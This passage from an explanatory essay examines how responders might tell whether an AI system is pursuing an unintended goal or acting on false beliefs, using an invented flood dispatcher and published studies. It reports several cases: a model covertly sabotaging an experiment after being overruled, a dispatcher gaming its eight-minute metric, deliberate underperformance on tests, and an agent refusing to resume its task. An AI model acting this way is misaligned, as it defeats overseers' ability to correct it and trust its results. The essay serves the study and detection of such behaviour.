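Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild mistakes in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, can also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they find that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the goal grows only in proportion to the error in the planner. Observers can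 also try to learn the agent's biases from data. In simulations with five types of bias, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this worked better overall than assuming either perfect or noisy planning.

Better models of planning probably help, but they help least when the system's beliefs about the world are in dispute, as in the invented flood.

### What the training history adds

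Engineers know far more about an AI system's origins than anyone knows about a person's. The training history makes some of the absurd pairs very unlikely, because it would be strange if training for quick ambulance arrivals produced a dispatcher whose every action went against its own goals.

However, different motives can earn the same reward in training, as they did in CoinRun. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this point about several popular predictions of what advanced AI systems will want. Some researchers expect such systems to seek reward itself, and others expect them to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A system with either motive would do well in training.

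The history therefore helps a responder judge which explanation is more likely before the first flood call comes in. A responder who knows how the developers scored the dispatcher should be more suspicious of the eight-minute figure, while learning that nobody has updated the road map for three years is a reason to suspect the map more.

### Watching the system in different environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two reasons why behavior can leave a goal uncertain. The first is harmless: some goals lead to the same decisions, as when every score is doubled. The second is that the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments can remove this second kind of uncertainty, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the precision required.

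Cao and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions, watching agents with the same goal in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover that goal, up to an added constant that affects no decision. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two environments suffice. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in measuring the behavior can become large errors in the inferred goal.

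The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that contain the same features in different layouts. Feedback in one world yields a goal that works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the other leaves several goals possible, and a learner that picks the wrong one can fail in the first world.

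The two-environment theorems assume an agent that plans in a known, near-optimal way and understands each environment correctly. Without those assumptions, observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the policy π already includes the agent's behavior everywhere. A dispatcher with an outdated map responds to the roads on its map, so moving it to a district with different real roads may not change its decisions in the way the theorems require.

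In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions an observer can rule out when a system faces new conditions. They assume that the system acts on an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the conditions where observers have watched it.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works in its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far, but they imply different choices for the new patients. An observer could rule out a treatment only by showing that the AI must rate the other one higher. This means the other treatment's lowest possible advantage, on a scale from −1 to 1, would have to be above zero.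 The lowest possible advantage is −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other, so the observer can't rule out either.

Bellot and colleagues prove that watching a system in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, but the range widens again if the system pursues a proxy goal. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which also indicates health at least 90% of the time that the intended measure does. The two figures then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended measure, both fall to −1, and the observer cannot use the AI's past behavior to predict its decisions.

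### Giving the dispatcher a verified road map

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game that suggests a more direct test. Alice holds a hand that loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want money, and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but each predicts the call when combined with the matching belief. An observer could learn more from a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards, because her belief would no longer be in question. (Reading the procedure that Alice follows could also help, if the observer could be sure what each part of it meant.)

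Responders can do something similar by giving the dispatcher a verified road map. They can measure how much they would learn with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what they observe if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio gives their new odds.

In the invented flood, suppose both explanations give a 0.9 chance that the dispatcher leaves a distant call waiting. It left 18 of the first 20 waiting, so the likelihood ratio is

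(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) = 1

Both explanations predict this record equally well, so responders can't tell from the 20 calls which one is right. Another 200 calls wouldn't help if both explanations predicted those equally well too.

Now the dispatcher receives the verified map. Suppose that it sends a crew to a distant call with chance 0.8 if the old map was the trouble, and 0.2 if it avoids long trips. It sends crews to four of the next five calls. The ratio in favor of the map explanation is

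(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 64

A responder who began with even odds should now be about 98% confident that the map was the problem. One who began at 10 to 1 in favor of the eight-minute habit, perhaps because of how the developers trained the system, should now favor the map by 6.4 to 1. Each crew sent multiplies the odds in favor of the map by four, and each call left waiting divides them by four, so sending crews to only three of the five calls would have multiplied the odds by just four.

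The figure of 64 assumes that the calls are independent, given either explanation. They may not be. The four successful calls might have come from one street within a few minutes, and the dispatcher might have settled all of them with a single routing decision. They would then count as one success, to set against one failure:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1

The evidence would have disappeared, although the number of ambulances leaving the station would be the same.

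A change in conditions can weaken the evidence in a similar way. If calls from the rest of the city happened to become rare just after the new map arrived, sending an ambulance on a long trip would no longer put the eight-minute figure at much risk. A dispatcher that protects the figure might then send a crew with chance 0.7 instead of 0.2, and seeing crews sent on four of five calls would favor the map explanation by only about 1.1 to 1.

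*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also lists ways interventions can go wrong, based on experience with language models. An intervention may be incomplete. For example, the dispatcher might keep using stored routes from the old map, and responders would wrongly blame its goal. An intervention may also have side effects, as when the staff who load the new map also restart the system and clear a backlog. Or two causes may interact, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. The essay advises investigators to be cautious when a predicted change fails to appear, because the test may be faulty. It also advises them to collect several pieces of evidence that don't share the same weaknesses.

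The calculation also compares only two explanations. The dispatcher might instead have been ordered to keep crews out of floodwater and interpreted the order as covering the whole district. It would then probably keep leaving calls waiting even with the new map, and the low count of crews sent would favor the eight-minute habit over the old map, although neither was the cause.

Despite these problems, an intervention is the most useful of the replies for responders, because it can make two explanations that predicted the same behavior predict different behavior. Responders can also run other kinds of tests, including some that don't involve the map.

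### What a crisis adds and takes away

A crisis creates situations that were absent from training, and in some of them, goals that used to lead to the same behavior lead to different behavior. The invented flood had this effect because it made some trips long. But it also closed roads and left the map out of date, and both changes pushed the dispatcher toward leaving distant calls waiting. This is why the first 20 calls were so uninformative.

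Bellot and colleagues prove that if a system learns only that part of its environment has shifted, and not how, its past behavior can't rule out any decision. Knowing something about the new conditions helps, but not always enough. In their medical example, an AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure instead of 40%, and their method still can't exclude either treatment as the AI's choice.

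Responders also can't base figures like 0.8 and 0.2 on ordinary days, because on those days an ambulance could usually reach the distant district within eight minutes. They would have to estimate the figures during the flood, from a handful of calls.

Investigators also lose the chance to run a controlled comparison during the flood. They would need the dispatcher to handle some distant calls with the new map and similar calls, in the same hour, with the old one. That would mean knowingly leaving some callers to a map that may be the reason no help is coming. Investigators could make the comparison after the flood by re-running recorded calls, but only if someone had saved the dispatcher's inputs and its old map.

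## Whether consistent errors reveal a goal

If someone has saved the dispatcher's inputs, engineers can give it the same call many times and see whether it repeats its mistake. Many AI systems, including most language models, choose their outputs partly at random, so the runs may differ. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent a system's errors are, based on the idea that a system with a wrong goal will keep failing in the same way, while an incompetent one will fail differently each time. The measure is the most developed of its kind, but it is weaker evidence about goals than the researchers first suggested.

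### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose engineers run one situation several times. Call the result of a run x, the right result t, and the average result over all the runs m. Each run's distance from the right result has two parts:

x − t = (m − t) + (x − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the runs gives

average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The product of the two parts drops out because the differences x − m average to zero. The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is large when the average result is far from the right one. The second is the variance, which is large when the runs scatter around their own average. Error inconsistency is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

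error inconsistency = variance / (bias² + variance)

The researchers defined "incoherence" for a set of questions as the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if every run goes wrong in exactly the same way, and 1 if the errors cancel out on average. The name caused much of the later dispute.

In the invented flood, suppose engineers replay one call ten times on each of two dispatchers. The first dispatcher's ambulance arrives 12 minutes late every time. Its squared bias is 12² = 144 and its variance is 0, so it scores 0. The second dispatcher's ambulance is on time in five runs and 24 minutes late in the other five. Its average delay is also 12 minutes, so its squared bias is again 144. But every run is 12 minutes from that average, so its variance is also 144, and it scores 144 / (144 + 144) = 0.5.

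The first dispatcher may just have an old map, though it may look more like a system with a purpose. The map is the same in all ten runs, so it can produce the same needless detour each time. A dispatcher that delays distant calls to protect its eight-minute figure could also score 0, as could a program with an ordinary bug. A low score is a sign that the errors have a stable cause, but a false belief or a missing skill can be as stable as a goal.

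Real systems make consistent mistakes of this kind. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by language models on 200 questions with known answers. Models that took much the same steps every time were usually more accurate. But on the hardest questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases and got the answer wrong in 52 of them, though nothing suggests that they were aiming for wrong answers.

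### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Their developers have since released much stronger models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For the repairs, each software test that the repaired program failed counted as an error.

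The researchers generally ran each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the sample questions shown beforehand, using ten sets with three runs each. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers in almost every run. Someone who saw only one run could easily have concluded that the model wanted to stay switched on, or that it didn't.

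The clearest result is that error inconsistency rose with length when the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took. This held across all the tasks and leading models they measured. Models reason longer on harder questions, though, so difficulty might have explained the result. The researchers therefore compared runs on the same question, splitting them at that question's median length. The longer runs had much higher error inconsistency, although accuracy was similar in the two groups.

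That doesn't prove that long reasoning makes errors inconsistent. A run may become long because the model has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error inconsistency fell slightly for every leading model except Sonnet 4. Still, a system that has to make a long series of decisions during an emergency seems more likely to fail erratically than one that answers a single short question.

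The results on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger ones had lower error inconsistency on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models when tested on MMLU.

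In a separate toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers took this to suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

### What the score leaves out

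The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of "propensity", or willingness. The smallest models in the toy experiment missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path to it, and there is no reason to think they were pursuing a different goal. This objection seems right, and it matters to responders because the bias term combines the two explanations they are trying to separate.

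The essay also points out that a system with almost no errors can score close to 1, giving the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. That score would not show whether the model is safe. A third invented dispatcher might be on time in nine runs and 24 minutes late in one. Its squared bias is 5.76 and its variance is 51.84, so it scores 0.9. Whenever a system either succeeds or fails in one fixed way, the score equals the share of runs that succeed, which is why the second dispatcher, on time in half its runs, scored 0.5.

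The version of the measure used for multiple-choice questions has a more serious form of the same problem. It replaces squared distance with a penalty based on logarithms, and uses a different kind of average. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when each answer is a single letter, the score for one question is approximately

(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g)

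Here p_m is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer, and p_g is the share that give the right answer. If the most common answer is right, p_m equals p_g and the score is about 1, even if the model rarely errs. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running made-up answers through the original code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that spread its nine answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, lower than the first model's score.

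This could explain why error inconsistency rises with model size, since larger models are more accurate. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two runs disagree and how often a run departs from the model's most common answer. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of the three model families.

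The finding on longer reasoning holds up better. Models were less accurate on questions that took them longer. Lower accuracy would tend to lower the score, but the score rose. Accuracy hardly differed between long and short runs on the same question, so it could not have produced the large gap in their scores.

### How the researchers responded

In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This means whether a model makes the same errors across repeated runs. It doesn't cover other things people might mean by coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one run fit together. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially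 for superintelligent systems, and promised changes.

Hägele and colleagues have revised *The Hot Mess of AI* since it first appeared in January, as it now cites work from March 2026. The conference abstract describes the effect of model size as "task and experiment dependent". They also revised their blog post, which now uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. In the post, they acknowledge that they need well-defined right answers, which limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

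But in the abstract, Hägele and colleagues still predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That is a lot to conclude from these tests, because they believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they worry that it would account for most of the error as models improve. The invented dispatcher, trained only on its eight-minute figure, has this kind of mismatch, so the forecast offers little reassurance about it.

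One commenter on the essay reasonably defended the measure by arguing that a capable system with a fixed wrong goal will usually know the best way to pursue it, so its failures should be consistent. There is no particular reason to expect mistakes to be consistent. If this is right, scattered failures are some evidence against a fixed wrong goal, even though consistent failures are poor evidence for one.

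Even scattered failures don't clear a system, however. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained to write insecure code, which made it misbehave much more widely, averaged about 2.4. Asked whether it had goals its developers didn't intend, it declared in one run that it sought maximum power, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Training had made this model harmful without giving it a stable account of what it wanted. (It had also become worse at math, so some of the scatter may reflect lost ability.)

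Answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the answers. Graham and colleagues mention a test that forced models to choose between people of different nations. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. In the invented flood, two callers might have equally urgent needs and be equally far from the only free ambulance. A dispatcher that sent it to each caller in half the runs would be behaving sensibly.

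A high score also gives little guidance on what to fix. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model may lose track of information it received earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the information badly. To tell these apart, the essay proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision, then giving the model a way to ask for more. If the failure persists after both changes, the model's values become the leading explanation. The essay predicts that lost information will explain most of the scatter, but it reports no experiment.

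### Repeated runs during an emergency

Responders would need to run the system repeatedly on the same situation, but each situation in an emergency happens only once. The first 20 calls in the invented flood came from different callers at different moments, so they can't be treated as 20 runs of one call. To rerun a call, engineers would need the saved inputs and a copy of the dispatcher that can't send out real ambulances. Someone would also have to decide what the right result was, which may be hard while roads are still closing.

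A handful of runs can miss a rare variation. If a dispatcher behaves differently in one run out of ten, ten runs will all look the same about 35% of the time. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 4%. Hägele and colleagues found that about 30 runs per question gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for any one question. Responders may have only one call to examine. If operators have turned off the randomness in a system's choices, it may also repeat itself perfectly and score 0 whatever the cause of its errors.

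There is also a risk that responders will treat agreement between runs as confirmation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far repeated estimates from one model share the same errors, and found a correlation of 0.906. A standard formula converts N correlated estimates into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.906)

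For 30 estimates, this gives about 1.1. So if 30 copies of the invented dispatcher all treat a bridge as closed, responders learn that the dispatcher is consistent, but they learn hardly more about the bridge than they would from one copy.

Asking different models helps somewhat, but a firsthand report, such as one from a driver who has just crossed the bridge, would be better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, and that models from the same developer agreed more often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a unanimous verdict from ten AI judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent verdicts.

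Repeated runs can still be useful before anyone knows the cause. In an experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers to each question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. For the second invented dispatcher, which is late half the time, five independent runs would include at least one good plan about 97% of the time, which helps if a person can recognize the good plan. With the first dispatcher, the ambulance would be late in every run. Responders would have to do the repeated runs before a crew leaves.

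Engineers should compare outcomes as well as actions between runs, because a system that keeps reaching the same bad outcome by different routes gives more reason to suspect a goal than one that repeats a single mistake. Suppose the invented dispatcher is protecting its eight-minute figure. It might send the nearest crew to another call in one run and keep that crew at the station in the next. Its actions would look inconsistent even though the distant caller waited both times. Some variation in method is normal in capable systems. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, even the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question.

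## Signs that a system is steering toward a goal

During a flood, responders may have no saved inputs or spare copy of an AI dispatcher to rerun, but they can still watch how it handles each new call and change what they tell it. Five signs are evidence that a system is steering toward a goal. It still does the separate parts of the task well. Its errors all favor one measurable quantity. When someone blocks one route to an end, it finds another. It improves little when people supply missing facts or clearer instructions. It hides what it has done. No single sign is decisive, and a system acting on a mistaken belief can show several at once.

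### Skill in the parts of the task

A system that has lost its skill should do badly at the parts of its job as well as at the whole. If the hypothetical dispatcher can no longer plan routes around closed roads, it should send nearby crews the wrong way too. A dispatcher protecting its eight-minute figure should still route those crews well, just as the CoinRun agent dodged obstacles on its way past the coin. A dispatcher with an outdated map should also route them well wherever the map is still right. Retained skill is therefore evidence against a capability failure, but it does little to distinguish a mistaken belief from an unintended goal.

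Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn the comparison between parts and whole into a score. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given. They test the model on each part of a task separately, then simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. The score is

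(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

A score of 1 means the model uses its full ability, and 0 means it does no better than random choice. In the invented flood, suppose sending ambulances at random would have served 8 of the first 20 distant callers, and the dispatcher was skilled enough to serve 16, according to separate tests. It served 2, so it scores (2 − 8) / (16 − 8) = −0.75. Something is turning it away from those callers, but the score can't show what.

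Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025, all of which now have much stronger successors. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, which it could measure as often as it liked with a tool that had random errors of about 10%. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it only had to report a block's height, and most then chose a worse arrangement than they could have. The greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

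A model that measures carefully in one setting and skimps in another may be pursuing a different goal, or it may simply be worse at combining skills than at using them one at a time. The researchers point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. Urging the model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a low score is weak evidence for any particular rival goal.

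The sign can also lead responders to miss an unintended goal, because a system that has one may also have patchy skills, and responders may stop looking once they find one broken part. General competence isn't conclusive either. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model but comparatively poor at keeping to the user's task, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept to the task about as well as its capability would suggest.

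### Errors that all favor one quantity

A confused dispatcher's mistakes should improve the eight-minute figure about as often as they worsen it, while nearly all the mistakes of a dispatcher protecting that figure should improve it. This comparison uses different calls, so unlike the test of consistency across repeated runs, it doesn't require replaying any.

Forensic psychologists use similar reasoning to catch people who fake a disability or memory loss. They ask many questions with two possible answers. Someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right must have known many of the answers and avoided them. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. More than ten times, Tsuji laid out two small sets of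 coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would be wrong ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Responders could look for a similar pattern in live calls. Suppose that in the invented flood they find 12 pairs of waiting callers, with one free ambulance for each pair. In every pair the more urgent caller is beyond the eight-minute limit and the less urgent one is within it, and the dispatcher's map correctly shows both roads as open. A dispatcher that ranks callers by need should nearly always choose the more urgent one. If it can't tell which is more urgent, it should choose that caller about six times. Suppose it does so only twice. The probability of a count that low from guessing is

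(1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

The numbers in the bracket are how many ways there are to choose the urgent caller in none, one or two of the 12 pairs. Guessing seldom produces a score of exactly half, so the whole range of scores likely from guessing matters. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020) make this point about hearing tests in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*.

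Scoring below chance makes guessing an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish a goal. A software fault that reversed the urgency scale would produce the same choices. So could an outdated map that showed the roads to the urgent callers as closed. The pairs should therefore use roads that the map shows correctly. When a person scores below chance, the score reveals knowledge, and the circumstances usually suggest a motive, as with the theft suspect, who had an obvious reason to seem disabled. The dispatcher's motive would have to come from its training.

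The test also misses many fakers. In laboratory studies, it catches between 40% and 60% of them and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases, according to *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019). Nearly half of fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers so that their total looks like guessing.

Small language models told to underperform can also fail to score below chance, but for simpler reasons. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three of them to underperform deliberately on questions with ten possible answers, where guessing would score 10%. The lowest score across the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, answered E or F more than half the time, regardless of where the right answer was. When Cacioli instead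 asked for the least likely answer, the two models that had ignored the first instruction scored well below chance, in one case 2.4%. They knew enough to avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform had not led them to do so. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for shifts toward favorite answer positions instead, though it concedes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. An ordinary-looking error rate therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

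*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a model's errors can lean toward an object nobody asked it to get. The researchers had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves brought it closer to the key. Chance accounts for part of that, since up to two of the four possible moves shorten the distance to any given square. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. When they put a useless key on one of two equally short paths, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs.

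If a system is steering toward a quantity, that quantity should also influence its decisions more when more depends on it. Ambulance services across the United Kingdom once shared a target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England built the target into public ratings that damaged the reputation of services that missed it, and only England met it. This kind of comparison is useful, though the result isn't evidence of bad dispatching. Responders could compare the priority given to distant calls that an ambulance could just reach in eight minutes with the priority given to calls that it would narrowly miss. A sharp drop in priority at the limit would be hard to explain by road conditions.

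### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea. Its measure draws on Dennett, as the agent-or-device test does, but starts from a particular goal. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues that goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

The observer has to allow for imperfect skill. For a single decision, the predicted chance that the system takes action d in situation s is

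π_β(d|s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β U(d′, s))

Here U(d, s) is how well the action is expected to serve the goal, and β describes how reliably the system picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and a very large β means that it always picks the best one. The observer uses whichever β fits the behavior best. With k possible actions, the score is

average of [log π_β(d|s) − log(1/k)]

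MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that runs toward cheese, placed to its left or right, 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse an 80% chance of running toward the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse does is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a 50% chance yields log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that ran at random would score 0.

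A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. As in the coin test, getting something reliably wrong takes as much information as getting it right. The invented dispatcher, which chose the less urgent caller in 10 of 12 pairs, would score about 0.24 both for the goal of protecting its figure and for the goal of helping urgent callers, because the two goals call for opposite choices in every pair. An observer still has to check which goal the choices favor.

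The score depends heavily on which quantity the observer measures. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, a goal much like the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. If the observer overlooks the quantity that matters, the score can be misleadingly low. The score can also change when conditions do. Calculating it requires testing different behaviors in the same environment, which nobody can do with real callers, and MacDermott and colleagues have computed it only for small simulated worlds. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measurement is possible.

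Even without calculating logarithms, responders can reduce the risk of a false alarm by naming the suspected quantity before they look at the calls. If they instead tried 20 unrelated quantities on the 12 pairs, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look as suspicious as the eight-minute figure by luck alone.

### A new route when the first is blocked

When someone blocks what a system is doing, a system that has lost its skill will usually stall or repeat itself, while one pursuing a particular result has a reason to look for another way to reach it. Suppose an AI dispatcher is trying to keep its average response time low, and responders manually send the nearest crew to a distant caller. The dispatcher might reassign that crew to a nearby call a minute later. If responders then forbid reassignment, it might start listing distant calls as less urgent.

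The clearest example comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which placed language models in a simulated AI laboratory. In the scenario, the model had objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted its right to post in the discussion. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it openly cancelled the experiment, the team would restart it. It instead tampered with the experiment so that it would finish normally without having its intended effect. After argument had failed, the model used sabotage to pursue the same result. A model that had merely misunderstood the experiment would have had no reason to choose a method the team wouldn't notice.

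Persistence is good when the goal is the right one. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed partway through, and recorded whether they started again. Apart from Google's Gemini models, those that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on pursuing their assigned goals. A good dispatcher should find a detour when a bridge closes. Responders should worry when a system finds a new way to reach the same bad outcome. They should also distinguish new methods from repetition, because language models can get stuck in loops, which are more like habit than pursuit of a goal.

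A mistaken belief can also make a system persist. MCAS kept pushing the nose down while its sensor reading stayed wrong. In the hypothetical flood, a dispatcher whose map wrongly showed the district under water might use whatever means it had to recall every crew that responders sent there, to keep the crews safe.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day. Its jobs were all easy: it had to order goods by email, set prices, and tell a software assistant to stock the machine and collect the cash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried it. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that failed.

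Most of these runs went wrong at the same simple step. A supplier's email gave an order's arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were already there and told the assistant to stock them. They weren't due until later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. The agent could have waited a few hours, but it went looking for a larger problem instead.

In its shortest run, Sonnet also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to executives who did not exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The program repeatedly prompted it to continue its mission, but it refused, declaring that the business was dead and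 that this was now a matter for law enforcement.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked for them only once, before they came. It sent the supplier legal threats every day, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50.

Sonnet showed three of the five signs: it wrote fluent emails, tried one channel after another, and resisted instructions to go back to work. Someone who saw only these messages could easily conclude that the agents had turned hostile. But the other two signs were missing, since Sonnet reported its actions to everyone it could think of, and its errors didn't help it maximize any obvious quantity, as it was selling nothing. The trouble began with a false belief about a delivery and grew because Sonnet was poor at recovering from mistakes.

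One recovery supports this reading. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. Then it worked out from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it started selling again. Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents' limited memory was a simpler cause of the breakdowns, but found no clear link between the breakdowns and a full memory. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory filled.

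According to *AutoVend* (2026), Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, has since extended the simulation to a full year. *AutoVend* also says that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. That is true here, since a low bank balance could equally have come from bad pricing.

A system that doesn't try a new route when blocked may still be pursuing a goal. It may have only one way to reach that goal, or may not be able to find a second. If the hypothetical dispatcher can only recommend crews, and a supervisor starts ignoring its recommendations, it will look cooperative whatever its goal, because it has no other way to act.

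### Little improvement from facts or clearer instructions

If a system is acting on a mistaken belief, giving it the correct facts should quickly improve its behavior. If it has misread its instructions, a clearer order should help. Neither should make much difference if the system understood the situation all along and was pursuing a different goal.

Mistaken beliefs can explain many bad decisions even when the system has been given the facts. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's picture of the grid it was navigating from the model's internal activity. The prompt contained the full grid, but the reconstruction was imprecise, especially about walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This figure is only a rough guide, because the probe makes errors of its own and attempts to change the model's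 behavior by altering its internal activity had limited success. Still, the result suggests that a system can fail to take in a fact it was given.

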